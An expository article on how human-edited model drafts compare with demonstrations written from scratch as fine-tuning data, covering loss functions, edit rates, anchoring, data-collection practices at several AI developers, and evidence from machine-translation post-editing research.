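# Human-edited model outputs as fine-tuning demonstrations, compared with demonstrations written from scratch

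## Two ways to make an example answer

A language model first learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a piece of writing continues. It can then produce fluent text of almost any kind, but it may well respond to a question with more questions, since questions often come in lists. Developers building an AI assistant therefore train the model further on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers, which makes similar answers more likely. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, and each example answer is called a demonstration.

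People make demonstrations in two main ways. For a scratch demonstration, a person reads the prompt and writes an answer without seeing any model output. For an edited demonstration, a model writes a draft and a person, called the editor, corrects it. The corrected text then becomes the training target. Contractors paid by developers to write, edit or judge answers do much of this work, but a doctor who corrects a machine-written note at work creates the same kind of record.

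### The training step

A language model handles text as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During supervised fine-tuning the "tokens so far" are the prompt plus the first part of the demonstration, and each training step adjusts the model's parameters so that the demonstration's actual next token becomes more probable. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss. For a prompt $x$ and a demonstration $y$ of $T$ tokens, it is

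$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $y_t$ is token $t$ of the demonstration, and $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before it. The sum usually covers only the answer, so the model uses the prompt as context but isn't trained to produce it. For example, Cohere masked out the loss on the prompt when it trained its Command A models, according to the technical report *Command A* (2025).

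If a model assigns probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a demonstration, they contribute 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30 to the loss, using natural logarithms. The least likely token therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the total. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Here it is about 2.9, roughly the same as if the model had three equally likely tokens to choose from at every step. Lower perplexity means that the model assigns the text a higher probability. Text that a model generated itself tends to have low perplexity for that model, which is one reason the model may learn little from the untouched parts of an edited draft.

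The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the answer, so developers use the same loss for edited demonstrations as for demonstrations written from scratch.

The two routes do leave different records. Scratch writing yields a prompt and an answer. Editing yields a triple: the prompt $x$, the draft $d$ and the edited answer $e$. A developer can discard the draft and train on $e$ alone, or keep both texts as a preference pair, two answers to one prompt with one of them marked as better. Direct preference optimization is a method that trains on such pairs, raising the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, as measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. With the edited answer as the better one, its loss is

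$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{p_\theta(e \mid x)}{p_0(e \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(d \mid x)}{p_0(d \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $p_0$ is the frozen copy, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how tightly training ties the model to the copy.

Researchers can also use the triple to measure how much the editor changed. The edit rate is the number of words the editor inserted, deleted, replaced or moved, divided by the length of the edited text. It comes from research on machine translation, where post-editing means correcting a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch.

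### One question, answered four times

The following example is invented. The prompt is "When is the next leap year after 2096?" and a model drafts this answer:

> Great question! The next leap year after 2096 is 2100. Leap years occur every four years to keep the calendar aligned with the seasons.

The year in the draft is wrong. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so 2100 is not a leap year and the correct answer is 2104. Two editors correct the draft separately. The table shows their edited versions and what each would have written without a draft.

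| | First editor | Second editor |
|---|---|---|
| Edited draft | The next leap year after 2096 is 2104. Leap years usually occur every four years to keep the calendar aligned with the seasons. | The next leap year after 2096 is 2104. Leap years occur roughly every four years to keep the calendar aligned with the seasons. |
| Written alone | 2104. You'd expect 2100, but a century year only counts if 400 divides it, and 400 doesn't go into 2100. | That's 2104, eight years on. The calendar drops three leap days every four centuries, and the one in 2100 is among them. |

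The first editor deleted "Great" and "question", replaced "2100" with "2104" and inserted "usually". Those four edits produced an answer of 23 words, so the edit rate is 4/23, or about 17 percent. Turning the draft into the answer the same person would have written alone would take 24 edits, replacing 20 words and deleting the other four. That answer has 20 words, so the rate is 120 percent.

An edit rate measures how many words changed, but not what the changes did. Half of the first editor's edits removed a pleasantry, and one in four corrected a false answer. A low rate can mean that the draft was good or that the editor rushed.

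Anchoring is the tendency of edited text to stay closer to the draft than what the same person would have written alone. The edited answer in the first column is correct and would pass a check for errors. But when the same person wrote alone, they opened with the year and then explained why 2100 doesn't count, which is probably what someone asking about 2096 wants to know. The edited version explains why leap years exist instead. The editor kept that sentence because adding "usually" made it true, and nothing in the draft showed that the explanation about 2100 was missing.

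In real data, the bottom row of the table is normally blank, because an editor who has worked through a draft can no longer produce the answer they would have written without it. To measure anchoring, researchers have to compare people who saw a draft with others who didn't, or have the same people work with a draft on some prompts and without one on others.

Homogenization is a loss of variety in wording, structure or content across a set of texts, so it takes at least two answers to see it. The edited drafts in the table differ only in one adverb and its position. The answers written from scratch share little beyond a couple of dates, since one states the rule and the other counts the dropped leap days. If anchoring in practice is roughly as strong as in this example, a thousand demonstrations edited from the same model's drafts will be far more alike in opening and length than a thousand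 written from scratch. Experiments are needed to measure how strong anchoring is in practice.

Training on demonstrations written from scratch doesn't guarantee varied output either. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on essay feedback written by people. Its comments used significantly fewer distinct words than the human feedback, after controlling for length, and repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often. Questions appeared in 41.5 percent of its comments, compared with 27 percent of the human comments in the training data. Showing that edited data made a model's writing monotonous therefore requires a comparison with a model trained on demonstrations written from scratch.

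### From written answers to generated ones

In 2022, the standard method still relied on people to write example answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT was a version of the GPT-3 language model trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the demonstrations. Candidates had to pass a screening test that included writing answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers graded these answers on a seven-point scale, with a soft cutoff at six.

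The dataset was small by later standards, with 12,725 training prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of them, and customers submitted the rest. The contractors did less writing than this count suggests, because they often supplied one instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI made multiple training prompts from it by drawing different sets of examples. The demonstrations were also short, averaging 38 tokens on the contractors' prompts and 88 on customers' prompts. Contractors still preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those GPT-3 gave with a carefully chosen prompt. OpenAI then trained the model further on people's rankings of its answers.

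Model output soon became a training target too. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, a model from the same period, on human-written demonstrations and unedited model answers that human judges had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. (The OpenAI page with this description has gone offline; *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces it.) Selecting answers this way takes little work, but a judge has to accept or reject the whole text, so a good answer with one wrong date is rejected. An editor can correct the date and keep the answer.

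By 2024, models were generating most of the data Meta used to fine-tune Llama 3. For each prompt, Meta sampled a batch of answers and kept the one scored highest by a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Human annotators mostly compared answers and could edit the better one.

Recent datasets are so large that a return to writing examples by hand is hard to imagine. The Chinese company DeepSeek fine-tuned its reasoning model R1 on 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). About 600,000 of them are worked solutions that an earlier version of the model produced; DeepSeek sampled several per prompt and kept only the correct ones. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of public instruction data and custom data, which includes both prompts written by people and synthetic instructions from stronger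 "teacher" models. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models trained on mostly synthetic tasks. Their developers mainly used two existing models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to invent the tasks and carry them out. For one phase of training, they kept every result without checking whether it was correct.

Developers now use human writing and editing at particular points in the process. DeepSeek used editing to set the style of a small set of readable reasoning examples, which it needed before the main round of fine-tuning. The raw reasoning of an earlier model, R1-Zero, could be messy and switch languages partway through, so annotators rewrote some of it in a natural, conversational style. DeepSeek then put the before-and-after pairs into a prompt to have a language model rewrite more examples in that style, and people checked the output.

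For general instruction-following, Cohere's annotators rated two model answers to a machine-generated prompt. If one was better but still fell short of the top rating, the annotator improved it. Cohere used these rewrites directly for supervised fine-tuning and collected preference pairs from the same sessions. For complex tasks in languages other than English, it used both edited model answers and answers written from scratch. *Command A* reports that editing helped increase the amount of data, while writing by hand helped improve its quality.

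Cohere's own experience casts doubt on the assumption behind that division of labor, that the hand-written answer is better. When Cohere sampled answers from several of its models and kept the one its reward model scored highest, human evaluators found that these answers could match or beat the human-written reference answers in many multilingual datasets. A contractor writing in a second specialty, late in a shift, may not produce a strong answer.

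The two routes can also be hard to separate within a single project. *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026) presents a set of dialogues that respond to hate speech and misinformation. In one arrangement, annotators corrected complete dialogues from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In another, they picked the best of several options, edited it if necessary, or wrote a new response. The new responses contain no model text, but their writers could read the options first, so they weren't strictly written from scratch. A dataset that labels them "human-written" may still contain some anchoring to those options.

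People also edit model drafts of their own documents, without intending the edits as training data. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined clinicians' edits to notes drafted by a commercial product, using data from 30,000 patient encounters. They estimate that over 45 percent of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support. For example, a doctor might correctly add a recent lab result that the model never received. This improves the medical record, but using the edited note as a demonstration trains the model to state lab results it doesn't have. When the researchers fine-tuned models on simulated edits of this sort without filtering them, the models produced more unsupported content.

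A clinician writing the whole note alone would draw on the same private knowledge, so demonstrations written from scratch share the problem. An edited note has the advantage that comparing it with the draft shows which statements the clinician added, so Jeong and colleagues could find the unsupported ones and undo them before training. However, the clinician might have left the rest of the draft unchanged because it was right or because it was already there. Both methods produce a text that a person has approved, and the loss function treats the two kinds of text identically. Does an edited answer teach a model the same thing as one written from scratch?

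## Collecting edits: drafts, instructions and records

How edited outputs compare with demonstrations written from scratch depends partly on how the edits were collected. Collectors have to pick a model to write the drafts, decide which drafts are worth editing, tell editors what to change, check the results and store them. All of these choices affect how much of the model's text ends up in the training data.

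NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of how its edits were collected. One group of people wrote feedback on model answers, and a separate group then edited the answers to address it. The collection includes the original answers, the feedback and the edited versions, with 14,461 edited answers in the main editing dataset. NVIDIA wanted the edits to train a model that rewrites another model's answer after reading feedback on it. But the edited answers are complete replies to real users' prompts, so a developer could also train an assistant on them as ordinary demonstrations.

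### The drafting model

A developer can take drafts from the model it is training, from a stronger model or from a mixture. NVIDIA used a mixture of at least 17 models from six companies, ranging from 2 billion to hundreds of billions of parameters, and took more drafts from the larger ones. It wanted its editing model to handle answers from any source, including weak ones. NVIDIA generated each draft by always taking the most probable next token, so the variety came from using many models and prompts.

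Licensing also restricted which models could write the drafts. Editors leave much of a draft in place, so the license terms for the model's output also apply to much of the finished dataset. NVIDIA picked models whose licenses permit commercial use. Many of its prompts came from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and in multi-turn conversations NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's replies with output from the drafting models.

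Meta took drafts for Llama 3 from its own latest models. After each round of training, it deployed several versions, which could differ in their training data and methods, and collected answers to each prompt from two of them. Editors could therefore correct mistakes that the current model actually made, and Meta could make the prompts harder as the model improved. But versions of one model probably share many habits of phrasing, and an editor may not notice a habit that appears in both answers.

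### Which drafts to edit

Drafts cost far less than people's time, so it makes sense to generate more than needed and discard most of the bad ones before review. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, paid $678 for 372,404 drafts from a mid-sized version of GPT-3, or about a fifth of a cent each. Each draft was a pair of sentences for a reasoning exercise in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Simple rules removed about 85,000 drafts, mostly pairs of identical sentences. The researchers then kept the half on which an existing model's predictions had varied most during its training. They paid for human review only after this filtering, at 12 cents per review.

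No such automatic measure exists for open-ended chat answers, so NVIDIA used human judgment. Three to five people read each draft and wrote 50 to 250 words of feedback, starting with a rating on a five-point scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". They saw two answers to the same prompt before finalizing their rating of either, which discouraged harsh ratings for small faults. NVIDIA then kept the three pieces of feedback whose ratings agreed most, because an early inspection suggested that outliers tended to be wrong.

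For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA sent a draft to an editor only if most raters had scored it in the middle of the scale, because a perfect answer leaves an editor nothing to improve and an unhelpful one needs a complete rewrite. This saves editing time, but a developer who wants demonstrations shouldn't drop the two extremes. The perfect drafts can go into the training set as they are, much as OpenAI used top-rated model answers for text-davinci-002. Where the drafts were unhelpful, a person can answer the prompts from scratch. Without these answers, the training set would lack examples for the prompts on which the model does worst. NVIDIA also filtered out potentially unsafe prompts, so HelpSteer3 contains little evidence about how people edit refusals of dangerous requests.

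As part of the editing task, Meta had annotators choose the better of two answers and record how strongly they preferred it, on four levels from marginally to significantly better. They could then improve the preferred answer by editing it themselves or by telling the model what was wrong and having it try again. When they did, Meta could rank the edited answer first, the chosen one second and the rejected one third. It used these rankings, each of which provided three pairwise comparisons, to train its reward model.

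Annotators have less to fix when they start from the better answer. Prompting the model for a new attempt takes even less effort, but the model may then have written every word of the "edited" answer. Someone who later uses these answers as examples of human writing would want to know which ones a person typed.

### Light and full editing instructions

Translation companies have long written instructions for people who edit machine output. ISO (2017) published an international standard for this work, ISO 18587, which is now due for revision. Slovenia's standards institute, SIST (2017), adopted the text unchanged. The standard defines two levels of post-editing. In full post-editing, the editor aims for a result comparable to a human translation. In light post-editing, the editor aims for a "merely comprehensible" text without trying to match human work. The standard's requirements cover only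 full post-editing, and light post-editing appears in an annex for information.

Guidelines differ on what light and full editing involve. In *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels*, Nunziatini and Marg (2020), of the translation company Welocalize, compared guidelines from several bodies. These broadly agree that light editing should get the meaning right and ignore style, but they differ on whether to correct grammar, spelling and terminology. For full editing, ISO 18587 recommends following the client's style guide, while guidelines from the industry group TAUS accept a style that falls short of a native-speaking translator's.

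The labels "light" and "full" editing describe the quality of the finished text, not the effort needed to reach it. A good machine translation into Spanish may need only a few changes to reach the full standard, while a poor one into Finnish may need heavy work to reach the light standard. People who read the labels as a measure of effort wrongly assume that the good draft needs light editing and the poor one needs full editing.

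Both levels can be adapted to chat answers. The table shows one way, using the earlier leap-year draft.

| | Light editing | Full editing |
|---|---|---|
| Aim for a translation | Accurate and understandable | Comparable to a human translation |
| Aim for a chat answer | Correct, safe and responsive to the question | As good as a skilled person's own answer |
| The editor changes | False statements, missing warnings, parts of the question left unanswered | Also the order, length, tone and choice of what to explain |
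| Leap-year draft | Replace 2100 with 2104 and add "usually" | Also cut the greeting and the line about seasons, and explain why 2100 doesn't count |

Light editing carries over from translation to chat fairly easily, because an editor can check each statement in the draft. Full editing is harder to define for chat. A translator can find omissions by comparing the draft with the source text sentence by sentence. A chat prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the editor has to work out what a good answer would include while reading a draft that leaves some of it out. Asking editors to answer the question in a few notes before they open the draft might help, though it takes up some of the time that editing is supposed to save.

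A reader of a lightly edited help page wants the information and can put up with clumsy wording, but a model fine-tuned on edited drafts learns from the wording too. If a developer tells editors to ignore style, it is in effect choosing the drafting model's style for its own assistant. That may be fine if the developer already likes the style, but it should be a deliberate choice.

Nunziatini and Marg recommend replacing the labels "light" and "full" editing with a list of acceptable and unacceptable errors, agreed in advance for each job. One of their clients needed only accurate help articles, but product names had to stay in English. Standard light-editing instructions don't necessarily require editors to fix literally translated product names, so their company added a rule and gave editors a list of the names. Another client wanted the formal Spanish "you" throughout, which meant changing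 sentences that were already correct. The same approach would suit chat data. A developer could ask for light editing plus a rule to delete opening compliments, and save the expensive full edit for prompts where structure and explanation matter most.

Welocalize normally trains its editors to keep as much of the machine's text as possible so that they work faster. Liu and colleagues also asked for minimal changes, but to protect the quality of the data. In their pilot studies, workers who revised freely often reintroduced familiar patterns from earlier crowd-written datasets that let a model guess the right label without following the reasoning. Asking editors to change little can therefore keep such patterns out of the data, but it can also prevent improvements.

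Under these instructions, workers changed very little. Two workers reviewed each of 118,724 drafts and could revise it, leave it alone or discard it. Only 3.54 percent of the 107,885 examples in the final dataset contain a revision. In about three-quarters of the revisions, the new sentence was between one word shorter and two words longer than the original.

The 3.54 percent understates how often people edited, because Liu and colleagues kept a revision only if both workers had made one. If the two decided independently, each revised about 19 percent of the examples. They probably tended to revise the same flawed examples, which would put the individual rate between 3.54 and 19 percent, and even at the upper end workers left most drafts unchanged.

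Models trained on the dataset still beat models trained on MultiNLI, which is four times as large, on all eight outside tests, though they did about ten points worse on MultiNLI's own held-out examples. Crowdworkers had written the second sentence of each MultiNLI pair themselves. With so few revisions, the new dataset's success must be due mostly to the drafts, the filtering and the human labels, so the result is weak evidence about the value of editing. Single sentences are also much easier to leave unedited than answers of several paragraphs.

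The organizers of the Aya Dataset, by contrast, encouraged editors to add material. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers in a project run by Cohere's research community wrote and edited prompts and answers in 65 languages. The dataset has 138,844 original entries and 65,270 re-edited ones. The organizers asked editors to make the text better and richer, and urged them in one guideline to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Answers grew by 25 percent on average.

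The re-edited entries are a poor substitute for edited model drafts, though, because two-thirds of them began as another volunteer's writing. Only 7,757 began as the project's machine translations of existing datasets, and most of the remainder came from older datasets that people had converted into prompts and answers with templates. The entries first written by volunteers grew the most, by 40 percent. Defects in machine text therefore can't explain the growth, and the instruction to expand is the more likely cause.

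### Pay and time

Liu and colleagues paid 12 cents per review, whether or not the worker changed anything. The median worker earned $22.72 an hour, or about 19 seconds per example. A worker who spent a full minute on a careful revision would have earned at a rate of only $7.20 an hour. This may partly explain the low revision rate, although the instructions also discouraged changes, and the researchers didn't test other forms of payment.

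Payment per item also encourages editors to delete errors rather than correct them. Suppose a draft about a medicine gives a dose that looks wrong. The editor can look up the right dose, which might take five minutes, or delete the sentence, which takes five seconds. Both remove the error and earn the same fee, but deletion leaves the reader without the dose. Deletions also count toward the editor's edit rate, whereas leaving the draft unchanged might prompt questions from a supervisor.

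HelpSteer3 offers some evidence of this behavior. Early in the project, many editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. NVIDIA had these tasks redone, so it has both a bad edit and a good one that follows the feedback for 3,274 drafts. The drafts averaged 1,717 characters. On average, the bad edits shortened them by 122 characters and the good edits lengthened them by 33.

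Wang and colleagues think the bad edits were shorter because deleting is easier than writing. Both edits start from the same draft, so differences between drafts can't explain the gap. However, the changes in length had a standard deviation of over 700 characters in both groups, so many bad edits must have made the answer longer. The average change in length can therefore help flag a batch of bad edits, but length change can't be used to judge a single edit.

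The researchers also looked at cases where an editor disagreed with the feedback, and found that the people who had written the feedback were right more often. They suspect that editors avoid noticing problems that would take a lot of work to fix. People who only write feedback have no such reason to hold back. This is the best argument for dividing the work between two groups, and it applies under any payment scheme in which a big edit means extra effort. (NVIDIA's two contracting firms describe their pay as competitive or at least the local minimum wage, without saying whether they paid by the hour or by the task.)

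Hourly pay removes the penalty for careful work, but it also pays people more for working slowly. Another option is to base the fee for each draft on its feedback. If three people have already agreed that an answer has a false claim and a missing step, the developer knows before editing starts that the fee should be higher than for an answer with an awkward sentence.

Paying by the amount of change would create the opposite problem, unnecessary edits. Aya's volunteers earned points on a public leaderboard. Re-editing an entry earned up to three points, one each for rating it, editing the prompt and editing the answer, while writing a new entry earned two. A volunteer who saw nothing wrong with a prompt therefore had a small reason to change it anyway. Halfway through, the organizers added a quality score based on other volunteers' ratings, and the length of submitted answers rose noticeably.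 Volunteers had reason to write more, because the score's guidelines asked for longer answers and longer entries tended to get more approval.

### Checking the edit

The simplest check is whether the text changed at all. Aya released a re-edited entry only if the old and new versions differed by at least five characters, counting prompt and answer together. This keeps out duplicates, but minor changes to punctuation and spelling can still pass.

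Reviewers can compare an edited text with the original to judge whether the edit improved it. Aya's reviewers saw both versions and rated the new one from 1 (much worse than the original) to 5 (much better). If they gave less than a 5, they could edit it again themselves. A good final text doesn't prove that the editor contributed anything, since an excellent draft that someone made slightly worse might still look fine by itself.

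WANLI has a stricter rule that two people must independently see a need for revision. Liu and colleagues adopted it because many revisions greatly simplified the examples, despite the instructions. The rule filters out one person's arbitrary edits, but it also discards a real correction whenever the other worker missed the problem. The rule would make little sense for long chat answers, where two editors will nearly always both make changes, but different ones.

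When feedback is written before the edit, a developer can check whether the editor addressed it. NVIDIA required editors to write a short summary of their changes. It then used a language model to judge whether the summary addressed each piece of feedback, and removed any feedback judged unaddressed from the training example. The check took little enough compute to run on every example. But it tests only the summary, so an editor who describes a correction without making it would pass. Comparing the draft and the edited answer directly with the feedback would catch that.

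Translation companies use another check that would also work well for edited model outputs. At Welocalize, a linguist marks the errors remaining in a sample of the edited text, grades each by severity and compares the total with a limit agreed for that type of document. The linguist and the editor use the same error list, so an editor told to leave style alone doesn't fail for doing so.

### Storing the draft with the edit

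Each record should include the model's draft along with the edited version, since calculating an edit rate requires both. It should also include the drafting model's name and settings, the instructions in force at the time, any feedback, an anonymous code for the editor and the time spent. If the annotator had the model produce the new version, as Meta allowed, the record should include that too.

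Unchanged drafts also belong in the record. The published Aya data omits them, so users of the dataset can't calculate how often volunteers reviewed an entry and judged it good enough. Recording approvals and the time each one took also makes it easy to find careless editors, such as one who approves 95 percent of drafts in ten seconds each.

Stored feedback may help in training, though the evidence is modest. NVIDIA trained two editing models on the same edits, one with the feedback and one without, and used each to revise a strong model's answers. On Arena Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the revised answers scored 86.4 with the model trained with feedback and 84.5 with the other, but the margins of error overlap. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, the model trained without feedback did better, by 67.4 to 64.4.

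The stored drafts became valuable when NVIDIA's editing model developed a fault. Supervised fine-tuning had taught the first version to produce the edited answer from the prompt, the draft and the feedback, but in about 30 percent of cases it returned the draft unchanged, even when the feedback pointed out clear problems. It hadn't learned this from direct examples, since the human edits included no unchanged drafts.

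Wang and colleagues suggest that the token-by-token loss is the cause. Human editors keep most of a draft, especially near the beginning, so a model can learn to predict most tokens correctly by copying them from the draft.

NVIDIA generated the edited answers by having the model take the most probable token every time, which could have made this worse. Suppose that at each token the model gives a 95 percent probability to copying the draft and 5 percent to starting a change. It would then copy the draft to the end, whereas if it picked tokens at random according to these probabilities, it would almost certainly make a change within the first hundred. An ordinary assistant trained on edited demonstrations can't fail in quite this way, because it never sees the draft.

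To stop the editing model from returning drafts unchanged, NVIDIA went back to the 3,274 drafts that had both a good and a bad edit and made preference pairs from them. Half the pairs compared the good edit with the bad edit, and half compared it with the unchanged draft. NVIDIA trained a reward model on these pairs, then used it to train the editing model further with reinforcement learning. The editing model stopped returning drafts unchanged. Its Arena Hard score rose from 86.4 to 87.0, well within the margin of error, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 64.4 to 62.8.

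## What correcting machine translations does to the text

Translation is the best-studied case of people correcting machine output, partly because it allows a fair comparison. One translator can work from scratch while another corrects a machine's draft of the same source text. In *DivEMT* (2022), translators corrected drafts from two systems. The edited and from-scratch translations have to mean the same thing, so if the edited ones consistently use different wording, the draft is the likely cause. Chat answers are harder to compare because two people answering the same prompt may choose different content.

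Translations tend to be simpler and more conventional than texts originally written in the same language, and they carry traces of the source language. Linguists call these differences translationese. By analogy, post-editese means measurable features that distinguish post-edited translations from translations made from scratch.

### Four measures of post-editese

In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) looked for such features in three existing datasets that cover five translation directions. The European news dataset has between 101 and 272 sentences each for German to English, English to German and Spanish to German. The subtitle dataset has 600 sentences from English TED talks, translated into German and French. The Chinese news dataset has 1,000 sentences, translated into English. Editors did light post-editing on the European news and the subtitles, and full post-editing on the Chinese news.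 The drafts came from several generations of systems, from hand-written rules to neural networks.

Toral measured lexical variety with the type-token ratio:

$$\text{type-token ratio} = \frac{\text{number of different words}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

"The cat saw the dog" has five words, four of them different, so its ratio of different words to total words is 0.8. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat, so it's only fair to compare texts of similar length. Translations of the same source are usually similar in length.

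Lexical density is the share of words that carry content, as opposed to words like "the" and "of" that hold a sentence together:

$$\text{lexical density} = \frac{\text{nouns} + \text{verbs} + \text{adjectives} + \text{adverbs}}{\text{total number of words}}$$

The other two measures show how closely a translation follows its source. Someone translating from scratch may expand a sentence or condense it, while the older machine systems worked through it piece by piece and produced something of similar length. Toral took the difference in characters between a source sentence $S$ and its translation $T$, ignoring which was longer, and divided it by the length of the source:

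$$\text{length ratio} = \frac{|\text{length}(S) - \text{length}(T)|}{\text{length}(S)}$$

If a 100-character source sentence has a 120-character translation, the ratio is 0.2. A low ratio means the translation is close to the source in length.

For sentence structure, Toral replaced every word with its part of speech, so that "the cat sleeps" became "determiner, noun, verb". He trained one small language model on such sequences from the source language and another on sequences from the target language. He then subtracted one perplexity from the other:

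$$D(T) = PP(T, LM_{\text{source}}) - PP(T, LM_{\text{target}})$$

A translation whose word order is natural in the target language should have a high perplexity under the source-language model and a low one under the target-language model, which gives a high $D$. A low $D$ suggests that the source language's grammar has influenced the translation.

The table gives Toral's results as percentage differences from the translations written from scratch. Each cell gives the figure for the edited text first, then the figure for the raw machine output.

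| Texts | Type-token ratio | Lexical density | Length ratio | Part-of-speech score $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, German to English | −2.1 / −2.9 | −1.0 / −0.8 | −38.5 / −36.9 | −13.8 / −33.7 |
| News, English to German | −1.8 / −3.6 | −2.5 / −0.7 | −33.4 / −38.5 | −11.3 / −32.3 |
| News, Spanish to German | −1.3 / −5.9 | −4.3 / −4.5 | −25.2 / −21.0 | −8.6 / −20.7 |
| Subtitles, English to German | −3.9 / −10.9 | −3.5 / −5.1 | −3.4 / −18.8 | −6.3 / −18.7 |
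| Subtitles, English to French | −1.2 / −6.0 | −1.2 / −0.9 | +6.7 / −10.9 | −2.0 / −11.1 |
| News, Chinese to English | −4.8 / −7.0 | −0.5 / −2.4 | −9.9 / −9.1 | −3.3 / −3.1 |

In every row, lexical variety is highest in translations from scratch, lower in edited text, and lowest in raw output. Toral attributes this to machine systems favoring the translations that were most frequent in their training data. Editors restore some variety, but they see the draft's word before choosing their own. The part-of-speech scores also fit this explanation, except in the Chinese row. Lexical density fits it less well, because in three of the six rows the edited text is even less dense than the raw output.

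Each dataset has a flaw that could distort the comparison. Volunteers translated the subtitles from scratch, while professionals did the editing, so the difference could reflect the translators' skill as well as the method. Toral suggests this is why the French subtitles show the opposite of the expected result on length, since inexperienced translators tend to follow the source closely. For the Chinese news, the raw output came from a newer and much better system than the one behind the edits, so the second number in those cells wasn't measured on the drafts the editors saw.

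The European news dataset has the most serious problem. Its source texts were translations from Czech, and the people who translated "from scratch" worked from the Czech originals. The length and grammar measures therefore compare their work with a text they didn't use. This probably explains much of the 25 to 39 percent gap in length, which is far larger than in the other datasets.

The loss of lexical variety is the most convincing of the four results, because it appears in all three datasets despite their different flaws. But the loss is small, between 1 and 5 percent, and it wasn't statistically significant in the Spanish data.

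In the subtitles, neural systems translated better than the older statistical ones, but their output was less varied, and so was the text that editors made from it. In German, for example, edited neural drafts were 4.2 percent less varied than translations written from scratch, while edited statistical drafts were 3.5 percent less varied.

The type-token ratio measures variety within a single translation, so it can't detect homogenization across translators. Toral left the comparison of several people's versions for later work, but his review includes two studies in which several translators worked on the same source, and both point towards homogenization. Carl and Schaeffer found more literal translations and less variation in word choice when people edited machine translations, and Bangalore and colleagues found less variation in sentence structure.

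### A study that found no difference

Daems, De Clercq and Macken (2017), in *Translationese and Post-editese*, looked for post-editese and didn't find it. In a well-controlled comparison, thirteen professional translators and ten master's students each translated some English newspaper articles into Dutch from scratch and post-edited machine translations of others. This gave 87 texts of each kind, about 150 words long, with no significant difference in errors between the two kinds.

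The researchers picked the best versions of each article and showed them in pairs to 174 people, mostly translation students, who marked any text they thought was post-edited. They labeled 697 of 1,392 texts correctly, almost exactly what guessing would achieve.

A classifier did no better at separating the two kinds of text. The researchers trained it on 55 features of each text, including word length, perplexity and the type-token ratio. With the most useful features selected, it reached 68 percent accuracy in cross-validation on the training texts. On texts it hadn't seen, accuracy fell to 44 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

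There were only 16 unseen texts, though, so 44 percent means that seven were classified correctly. A classifier with a long-run accuracy of 65 percent would get eight or fewer of 16 texts right about one time in six. Daems and colleagues warn that they may have had too little data.

Their reader test is stronger evidence, but it is compatible with Toral's results. A 150-word text might contain 100 different words. If editing lowers variety by 4 percent, the edited version has 96, and no reader will notice. But the loss is clear in an average over hundreds of sentences. For fine-tuning, that average matters more than whether anyone can spot a single edited answer, because the model trains on the whole set.

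These translators also edited heavily, with an average edit rate of 52 percent overall and 58 percent for the texts in the reader test, so less of the draft was left to detect. *What Influences the Features of Post-editese?* (Castilho, Resende and Mitkov, 2019) compared light and full editing and found post-editese especially in the lightly edited texts and in certain subject areas.

### Equal errors, less variety

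Most studies that count mistakes find fewer in edited translations than in those written from scratch, or find no difference. Language models have strengthened that result. *Beyond Human-Only* (Liu, Riley and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven ways for Google to collect translations, ranging from translating from scratch to two rounds of editing. Expert raters marked the errors in each version and weighted them by severity, so a lower score is better.

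For English to German, newly commissioned scratch translations averaged 3.79 points per segment, where lower is better. GPT-4 drafts scored 3.30 unedited and 2.98 after a professional corrected them. For Chinese to English, scratch translations scored 2.05 and edited drafts from the best available system scored 1.87. The edited versions were significantly better than the scratch translations in both directions. Editing was estimated, from industry norms, to cost roughly 60 percent as much as translating from scratch.

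The choice of human translator mattered at least as much as the method. An older set of professional translations of the same texts scored 2.80 in German, which was better than the edited drafts. In Chinese to English, the older set scored 5.63, which was worse than every machine system in the study. A developer who compares edited answers with a weak set of answers written from scratch will conclude that editing is better, but a stronger set could reverse the result.

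The edited translations stayed close to their drafts. Liu, Riley and colleagues measured the overlap in word sequences on a scale where 100 means identical text. In German, the GPT-4 drafts scored 81 against their edited versions. Editors changed 68 percent of the segments in these drafts, compared with 35 percent when another person had written the draft. The researchers suspect that people overlook errors in human writing because its patterns are familiar.

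A corrected machine translation can have fewer errors and less variety than a translation written from scratch, because an editor can find errors by checking each sentence, but variety depends on the whole text. Suppose "however" occurs 20 times in a document. German has several good equivalents, including *jedoch*, *allerdings* and *aber*, but a machine could use *jedoch* all 20 times without making a mistake. An editor who reaches the fourteenth *jedoch* sees a correct sentence and moves on, whereas someone translating from scratch would probably have varied the word without thinking about it.

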